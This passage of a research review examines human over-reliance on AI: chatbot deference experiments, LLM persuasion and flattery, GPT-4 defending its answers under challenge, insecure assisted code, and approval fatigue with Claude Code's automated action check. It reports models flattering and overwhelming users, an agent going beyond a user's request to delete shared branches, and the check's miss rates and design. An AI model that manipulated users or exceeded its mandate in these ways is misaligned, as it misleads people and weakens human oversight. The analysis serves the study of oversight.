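Having the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people who had worked alone. Their accuracy across right and wrong advice was about 51%, only five or six points higher than that of people who had worked alone. People who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they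 were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep reasoning for themselves, as with a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because a person who surrenders stops deliberating altogether.

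However, the experiments don't show that people stopped deliberating. The researchers recorded what participants typed and counted every wrong answer that matched the chatbot's as surrender. They therefore counted someone who read the rationale, thought it over and found it convincing the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale. The difference matters for the remedy, because a pause might help the person who copied but would do little for the one who was persuaded.

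### Two figures for accepting wrong answers

In the paper's first experiment, participants accepted 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers. The rate was 73.2% across all three experiments and a small extra online sample. Both rates count only puzzles for which the participant opened the chat. The pooled rate is lower largely because half of the people in the third experiment received payment and feedback, and they rejected wrong answers much more often.

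The 80% figure therefore better reflects what people do without special encouragement, at least on these puzzles. The 73% figure averages the conditions the researchers chose to test. People rejected the chatbot's answer in the remaining 27% of the pooled cases, but in about a quarter of those they gave a different wrong answer.

The chatbot caused errors less often than people followed its wrong answers, because many people would have been wrong anyway. It gave exactly the answer that people tend to think of by themselves. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 53% of the puzzles for which it was wrong and followed it about four times out of five when they did, which comes to about 42 of every 100 puzzles. Participants without a chatbot got 54 of every 100 puzzles wrong, and those with a misleading one got 68 or 69 wrong. The chatbot therefore added about 14 errors per 100 puzzles,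 a third of the number on which people followed it.

Participants noticed some of the errors. They followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The intensive care doctors who stopped extreme doses had a d′ of about 1.5.

Some people were much easier to mislead than others. Those who reported more trust in AI on a questionnaire opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, consulted the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong.

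### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot for all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, 450 people worked without a time limit. About half of these earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. The table gives the accuracy of people who used the chatbot at least twice.

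| Condition | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% |

People who used the chatbot once or never scored about the same whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect.

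Time pressure is a good reason to use a reliable chatbot. Hurried users got 71% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right, while unhurried people got 47% right on the one puzzle they did without it. The time limit did not make people noticeably more willing to accept a wrong answer. They followed 72% of the wrong answers with the limit and 75% without it. But hurried users were worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one. In the pooled data, they did this 6% of the time when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, compared with 20% across all conditions.

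Payment and feedback made people considerably better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, raising d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2. People who received them still accepted 58% of the wrong answers, against 80% in the comparison group. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers (92% against 88%), so they had not merely become more suspicious.

The experiment tested payment and feedback only together, so it can't show which of them helped. The people who received both also did better on the puzzle without a chatbot, which 64% of them got right, compared with 42% of the other group. They may have learned to distrust the chatbot, or just worked harder at the puzzles.

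### Whether people learn that an assistant is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without payment. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Students in a pilot got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

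The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. In the instructions, the researchers had warned all participants that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically.

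In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The 128 students in the second followed the same procedure without feedback. In both, the fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
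| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students found an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, the assistant's record influenced them, but 61% still followed an assistant they had just seen fail every time. Indecision explains some of these cases, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance on questions they were so unsure of.

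The third experiment was a harder test. It assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not, and for the fifth question it used the one that each student was most confidently right about. Their average confidence in that answer was 95%. The assistant therefore argued for a wrong answer in every case. These are the results for students who held a conversation with it:

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
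|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so there is no reason to think that people prefer an unreliable assistant; they couldn't tell whether theirs was reliable.

All four figures in this table are rates of over-reliance. Feedback cut acceptance of the final wrong answer from 48% to 21% when the assistant's record was bad, but when the record was good, acceptance was 67% with feedback and 38% without. The 67% is arguably the most worrying figure, because these students had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, and two thirds of them then gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. The researchers had not planned the good-record comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result makes sense. Feedback on past answers shows how often an assistant is right, but not which of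 its next answers will be wrong. Calibrated trust requires knowing both, and most people now use assistants whose record looks much more like the good one.

Across the experiments, people's reliance on the AI started high and fell when they saw errors, with little sign of rising further after successes. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation gave way to it, even though it had no track record yet.

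The students without feedback did not believe everything the assistant told them. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. So they rejected nearly half of the false claims, but they did not go on to treat the assistant as unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude, without outside confirmation, that the assistant is at fault.

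Students' ratings also didn't match their behaviour when they did get feedback. In the first experiment, they gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of seven for reliability, but most of them followed it anyway. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or been instructed to mislead them, and rated the two about equally likely.

Chatbot users rarely get outside feedback on the answers they receive. People mostly ask about things they don't know, and advice about a diet or a career may take years to prove good or bad. By then, many other things will have affected the result. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. A user who wants feedback will usually have to check some of the chatbot's answers against an independent source. It is best to include a few answers that look right, because someone who checks only the suspicious ones won't learn how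 often the convincing ones are wrong.

### Conversation, human advisers and flattery

Half of the students in the third experiment did not talk to the assistant and saw only a one-line hint stating its answer, without reasons. On the final question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had talked to the assistant. With feedback, students also followed these hints more often when the assistant had always been right (25%) than when it had always been wrong (6%). Conversation itself therefore seems to persuade people, in addition to what they have learned about the assistant's reliability.

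Reasons can help users as well as mislead them. In the first four rounds, students without feedback who disagreed with the assistant switched as follows:

| Format | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Students could not tell right hints from wrong ones at all, but they could partly do so with arguments. Conversation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but far more for right ones.

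This benefit depended on what people already believed. Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and estimated that the AI's arguments were 17 percentage points more persuasive for true answers than for false ones when the participant was 90% confident. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Someone who asks a chatbot a question with no idea of the answer can therefore expect little protection from hearing its reasoning. Confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

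The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Of the 386 people recruited online, some played the adviser and others talked to GPT-5. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. On the final question, where the adviser always disagreed and was right half the time, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people and one with a mixed record persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

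The study does not show that people trust machines more than other people. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were members of the public who often didn't know the subject, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. When they had to defend a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, including "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". The AI did so in about 5%. A knowledgeable friend or a doctor would presumably have done better. The wider evidence is also mixed, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that AI models and humans differ in persuasiveness overall.

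People were better at spotting falsehoods from human advisers than from the AI. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people on the final question when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, and the difference between them was just short of statistical significance.

Jones and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations to find out what made the AI persuasive. Flattery stood out, with the odds that a participant switched 1.8 times as high in conversations where the AI flattered them, after allowing for other tactics. If 70% of people switched without flattery, this would mean about 81% switched with it.

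The comparison doesn't prove that flattery caused them to switch, because the AI may have paid more compliments to people who were already starting to agree with it. The researchers tried to account for this by looking only at the AI's first message and adjusting for what the participant had written before it. The association became stronger, with odds 2.5 times as high. That makes a causal effect more plausible, but only an experiment that adds flattery at random could establish one.

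Even if flattery contributes to misplaced trust, it is unlikely to be the main cause. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered users in 8% of conversations and the older GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet GPT-5 was still highly persuasive. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, which found that large amounts of information, not all of it true, persuaded people more than psychological tricks did. Developers can, and probably should, instruct their models not to flatter users, but a model that never flattered anyone could still mislead people with a long, well-organised argument.

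### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Careful users who doubt a chatbot's answer often question the chatbot about it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and five colleagues studied what happens next. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, written for a co-author's business school. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies as appeals to credibility, logic or emotion.

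Sources differ on the sample size. Walsh gives 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI, also gives 244 and reports 132 attempts at validation. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate the model's output, so most likely 244 took part and 72 of them challenged it.

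These consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed outright. GPT-4 usually responded by defending its recommendation more strongly:

- It began by adding statistics and other information in support of its original conclusion.
- If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion.
- After further questions it combined all of these, with more claims about its own credibility and more attempts at rapport.

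In one reply the chatbot apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". According to Skills4Good AI, it occurred in all 132 attempts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

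The published summaries are better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how its replies affected the consultants. Walsh quotes Randazzo saying that people end up persuaded or worn down, but gives no figure for how many dropped a correct objection. The classification also makes ordinary behaviour sound sinister. Someone who asks an analyst to justify a recommendation expects more arguments for it, and will probably get more data too.

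Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because if several brands were defensible investments, the model was not wrong to stick to its choice. A better test would use questions with known answers and compare how the model responds to challenges when its answer is right and when it is wrong.

That comparison is also what determines whether questioning the model is a useful check. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, stands by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A user who challenges an answer and sees the chatbot stand by it should now believe that it is right with a probability of

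**(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81**

The user has learned almost nothing from the challenge, although a page of new arguments may make them feel much surer. If the chatbot stood by only 30% of its wrong answers, the same calculation would give 93%, and challenging it would be worthwhile.

The conversations that Jones and colleagues collected are a real example of this, although the researchers had told the models to hold their position. The models retracted their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations in which it was false, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. A retraction was therefore excellent evidence that the answer was wrong. But retractions were rare (GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations), so when a model did not retract, the chance that its answer was false fell only from about 50% to 48%.

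An ordinary assistant without such instructions might retract its answers more readily, but that would not necessarily make it a better check. Chatbots can be too agreeable, and one that gives way whenever a user sounds displeased will also abandon right answers. Neither a retraction nor a defence from such a chatbot is good evidence of whether its answer was right.

A model is likely to be poor at checking its own work in the same conversation. If it got a fact wrong because of something in its training, the same training shapes its second answer. If it misread a table, the misreading is already in the conversation, and the new reply builds on it. A colleague who shares none of these sources of error might be a more useful checker, even if they are a worse analyst overall.

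Questioning the chatbot is still useful for getting claims that the user can check elsewhere. For example, a lawyer can ask for a case's court, year and docket number, then look it up. She would learn little from a yes to "are you sure this case exists?" Walsh passes on similar advice from the researchers, who recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI "judges" criticise the output. A judge that did not write the answer is less likely to defend it, but it may share the same gaps in its training, so it will be more useful if it consults the original documents than if it only reads the first model's argument.

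### How far the results carry over to real assistants

The laboratory studies made deference look more foolish than it usually is. Shaw and Nave's participants used what appeared to be ordinary ChatGPT, and nobody had told them it would be wrong half the time. People working alone got only 46% of the puzzles right, so it was sensible to expect ChatGPT to do better. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

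If a share q of the chatbot's answers is right, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy will be 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) per cent. This exceeds the unaided score of 45.8% when q is above about 0.36, so having the chatbot available could improve people's results on these puzzles even if most of its answers were wrong.

| Chatbot's answers that are right | Accuracy of people who behave as in the experiment | Accuracy of someone who copies every answer |
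|---|---|---|
| 36% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% | 80% |
| 95% | 69% | 95% |

With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the biggest loss would come from people who didn't open it and got the puzzle wrong. A campaign against cognitive surrender could easily make their results worse. People would probably use a reliable chatbot more than they used this one, so the figures in the middle column are probably too low for reliable chatbots.

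The puzzles also differ from everyday questions in that their wrong answers are tempting by design, so people accept them easily and would often have reached them unaided. Users usually have no prior opinion about an invented legal citation or a false date, so these errors neither reinforce a tempting intuition nor conflict with a correct one.

The effect of the instructions to mislead is harder to determine. A model told to argue for a falsehood will choose the most persuasive case it can find, while an honest model might express doubt or correct itself halfway through. On the other hand, a model that is unintentionally wrong does not have to defend a claim it could easily identify as false. Some of the false positions in the experiments were so awkward to defend that the models abandoned them. GPT-4.5 did so more than half the time when it had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles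 in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five instead of day nine. Jones and colleagues say that advisers might be more persuasive when their errors are inadvertent.

The participants also had less reason to be careful than many real users do. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, most of their participants were students, and each participant had only five short conversations in one sitting. Someone who relies on an assistant every day for a year may learn where it tends to fail, but may also stop checking its answers, especially if it seldom fails.

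Today's assistants would rarely get puzzles like these wrong, which makes it more reasonable for users to defer to them and harder to notice when they shouldn't. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, a user who checks 50 answers has about a 60% chance of finding no errors. That user would be in the same position as the students who had seen the assistant succeed four times out of four, most of whom then followed it to a wrong answer. As models improve, their remaining errors will also tend to be on harder questions, where users are less sure of their own view and the quality of an argument helps them least.

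Users do best to save outside checks for answers that are quick to verify and would have serious consequences if wrong. A lawyer should look up every citation before filing a brief, even if the chatbot has never invented one, because a lookup takes a minute or two and reading the chatbot's defence of the citation could easily take as long.

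## Programmers approving an assistant's code and commands

Programmers can test an AI assistant's answer by running it, which most chatbot users cannot do. But a program can do everything the programmer asked for and still be insecure, for example by letting an outsider alter its database. Running the program may not reveal this, and seeing it work may make the programmer more confident that nothing is wrong.

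### Security of code written with an assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks involving security. Thirty-three people had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of answers without security mistakes.

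| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number (in the language C) | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on every task they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant more were also more likely to give insecure answers.

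The size of the effect is uncertain because each person in the control group accounts for seven percentage points. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect. In that study, 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and half of them received suggestions from a less powerful Codex model. The assisted students made critical security errors at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. About 63% of the errors in their programs were in code they had written themselves. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The assistant did more harm on tasks where security depended on choosing the right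 library or anticipating a malicious user.

Later studies found no significant difference in security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build the login and link pages of a website using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The three groups' code was about equally secure, and programming experience affected security more than the assistant did.

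In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professionals two tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. On the harder task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with ten of the 22 without it. None of the programs was fully secure, although the researchers had told everyone that they would assess security. Only two people with Copilot and five without recognised that their program for this task was insecure. Copilot therefore doubled the number of working but insecure programs, without making any individual program noticeably worse.

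Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot. When the researchers later asked it to review the code against security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the cases in which the program failed to verify the identity of the server it was connecting to. Asking specifically about security is therefore worthwhile, but programmers shouldn't assume the revised code is safe.

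Neither study used a current model. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, and the paid version of Gemini dates from 2024. Today's assistants probably write safer code, so these figures are weak evidence of how many flaws programmers will now receive, but better evidence that programmers often fail to notice flaws.

### Defects that pass the tests

A more recent experiment measured this directly by planting the defects, so its results depend less on how good the model was. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an assistant that carries out a task in several steps and edits the files itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a "silent" defect in the remaining two, where the code passed the tests but broke one of the written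 requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. A manager might learn more by asking a programmer "did you check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "are you sure it's right?" Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect as on tasks where they missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though they presumably spent some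 of that time fixing it.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. This is consistent with the effect of feedback on chatbot users, although practice may explain some of the increase.

The effect of a visible failure seems to have been brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that one success may be enough to make people relax again, although those 11 tasks came from six people, so the exact rate is unreliable.

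### Permission prompts in Claude Code

A programmer who accepts bad code can often find the problem before the program goes into use, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs. It might delete files or send a password to another computer, and leave no trace in the finished code. Many coding agents therefore show a permission prompt before such actions, so the programmer can approve or reject them.

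People who review code carefully are not necessarily careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference was not significant.

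Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest set of figures, which cover the company's own coding agent. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for tasks.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The company then gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that can stand in for the user's approval.

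| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The automated check blocked 89% of the commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so they would have added little protection as a second check.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the command's timing was not random, the late group may have included more people who click quickly.

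### Why repeated approval decays

The first reason is that most prompts are harmless. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous, the programmer will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days. Reading each prompt for ten seconds takes about 17 minutes a day, which adds up to more than five hours of reading per dangerous request.

Each approval prompt also interrupts the programmer, who has often turned to other work, and the agent waits for an answer. Approving takes a moment and lets the agent continue, whereas rejecting means working out what it should do instead. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that stopping for a prompt every few seconds used up the time the agent was meant to save.

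Programmers get no feedback on whether approving a command was wise. A harmless command runs the same whether or not they read it, so skipping the text seems like a good decision every time. A harmful command may also show no effect for weeks, for example if it copied a password somewhere public.

After enough permission prompts, people answer them without taking them in. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Another developer told Salerno and colleagues that the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and "after that, I stopped caring". In their survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

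Many users eventually set the agent to stop asking for permission. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

This process explains the fall from 17% to 5% well, but not the low starting point. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. They may have brought the habit from their own work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine. Shorter sessions or more breaks would help only with the part of the problem that builds up during a session.

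Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to protect people either. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they approve.

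### Why people reject plans more often

An agent usually presents a plan once per task, before starting work, so reading it takes little time compared with the hours the agent might waste on the wrong approach. The plan is also easy to change because there is nothing to undo. When the agent asks to run a command, it is already partway through the task, and rejecting the command holds up work that the programmer has agreed to.

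A plan is also easier to judge than a command, because it describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language and programmers can compare them with what they wanted. With a command, they first have to work out what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Even a programmer who read that prompt carefully would not know what they were approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products consist of a raw command on a single line, which is among the least informative ways to present a request.

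The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because programmers reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, and plans are probably wrong far more often than individual commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

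Approving a good plan also doesn't determine which commands the agent will run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, but the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan that repeated the user's phrase would have been just as ambiguous.

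### Making the automated check the default

Anthropic responded to these findings by asking users for approval less often. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans used auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October the company announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

In auto mode, Claude can take read-only actions and edit files within the project without review. A separate AI model checks whether any other action is destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

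The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasons for them. Anthropic removed the reasons so that the agent's arguments could not lead the model to a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the model was worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands. Withholding the reasons is sensible because a fluent argument can easily persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

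### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The figures may still be right, but an independent group should repeat the experiment with commands it chooses itself.

The testers were also paid to work in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they had much less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose unsaved work or customer database is on the machine. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on their own projects, but it is hard to say by how much.

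The 97% approval rate is even weaker evidence. If two requests in every 1,000 are dangerous, a perfectly careful user who rejects only those will approve 99.8% of requests, and a user who reads nothing will approve 100%, so researchers can barely tell the two apart by their approval rates. To find out whether people are checking, researchers have to include requests they know are dangerous, as Anthropic did with the testers.

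The automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and it doesn't seem to have done so by blocking commands indiscriminately. In an earlier evaluation on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Both rates apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary use.

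The earlier evaluation was less favorable to auto mode, whose check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic said then that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence as a whole supports choosing the automated check over approving actions out of habit, but it doesn't show that the check is better than a careful reviewer.

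### Whether false security moves to the check

If an assistant uses permission prompts, a company's records might show that an engineer approved every command, even though the engineer read almost none of them. Removing the prompts at least avoids creating that misleading record.

But users may now believe that the check will stop anything dangerous, which is also false. In the tester study, it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Users can't easily discover this themselves, since they no longer see most commands. They have to base their trust on the measured miss rate, and so far most measurements have come from the company that sells the product.

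Developers' false sense of security has therefore shifted from manual approval to the automated check, but the check misses fewer dangerous commands. At the rates in the study, it would let through as many as manual approval only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many. If developers approving commands on their own machines catch half of the dangerous ones, that margin falls to about four and a half times. The margin matters because people will probably leave agents running for longer when nothing interrupts them.

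### Asking less often or asking better

People might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. A second saw only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

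| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated reviewer | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to users, so most prompts in that group concerned something the user hadn't asked for. People still approved nearly half of them. Users who could set rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, which mostly postponed the decision until the prompt appeared.

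The comparison has limits. Eighteen actions are too few to produce much fatigue, and Yan didn't randomly assign everyone in the third group. Many of the actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and some participants may have welcomed them. Fewer prompts could still help a programmer who would otherwise see hundreds.

Better prompts would tell the user what a command will do. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and whether it fits the user's task. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single command, because if one command is refused, the agent may try another way to get the same result. These proposals come from interviews and a survey, so it is not yet known whether such prompts would help people catch dangerous commands more often.

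In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The user is the best person to say whether they approved it, so it would make sense to let the check handle clear cases and ask the user when consent is in doubt, with a prompt such as "Delete 14 branches from the shared server? You asked to clean up old branches." Programmers seem to want something similar. In a small survey in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

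For some actions, it may be better to reduce the harm than to improve the approval prompt. If the agent works on a copy of the project with a recent backup, the user can undo a mistaken deletion in a few minutes, so the agent has little need to ask first. The user can then focus on actions that no backup can reverse, such as publishing confidential data.

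## Explanations shown beside an AI's answer

A programmer who must approve a raw command sees almost none of the reasons for running it. An obvious remedy is to show those reasons, as chatbots and many decision aids now do. The hope is that users will recognise a bad reason and reject the answer.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA turned explainable AI into an organised field with a programme launched in 2016. The programme's central objective was user trust, which differs slightly from calibrated trust because an explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer.

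In one early experiment that looked promising, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better still by always copying it. The explanations may have helped only by persuading them to copy it more often.

### The first large test

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this ambiguity by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone working with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

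On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation gave 88%, and explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Better explanations didn't solve the problem, since highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better than those chosen by software. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% on the AI's mistakes, which most people could see for themselves.

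### Explanations, sources and contradictions

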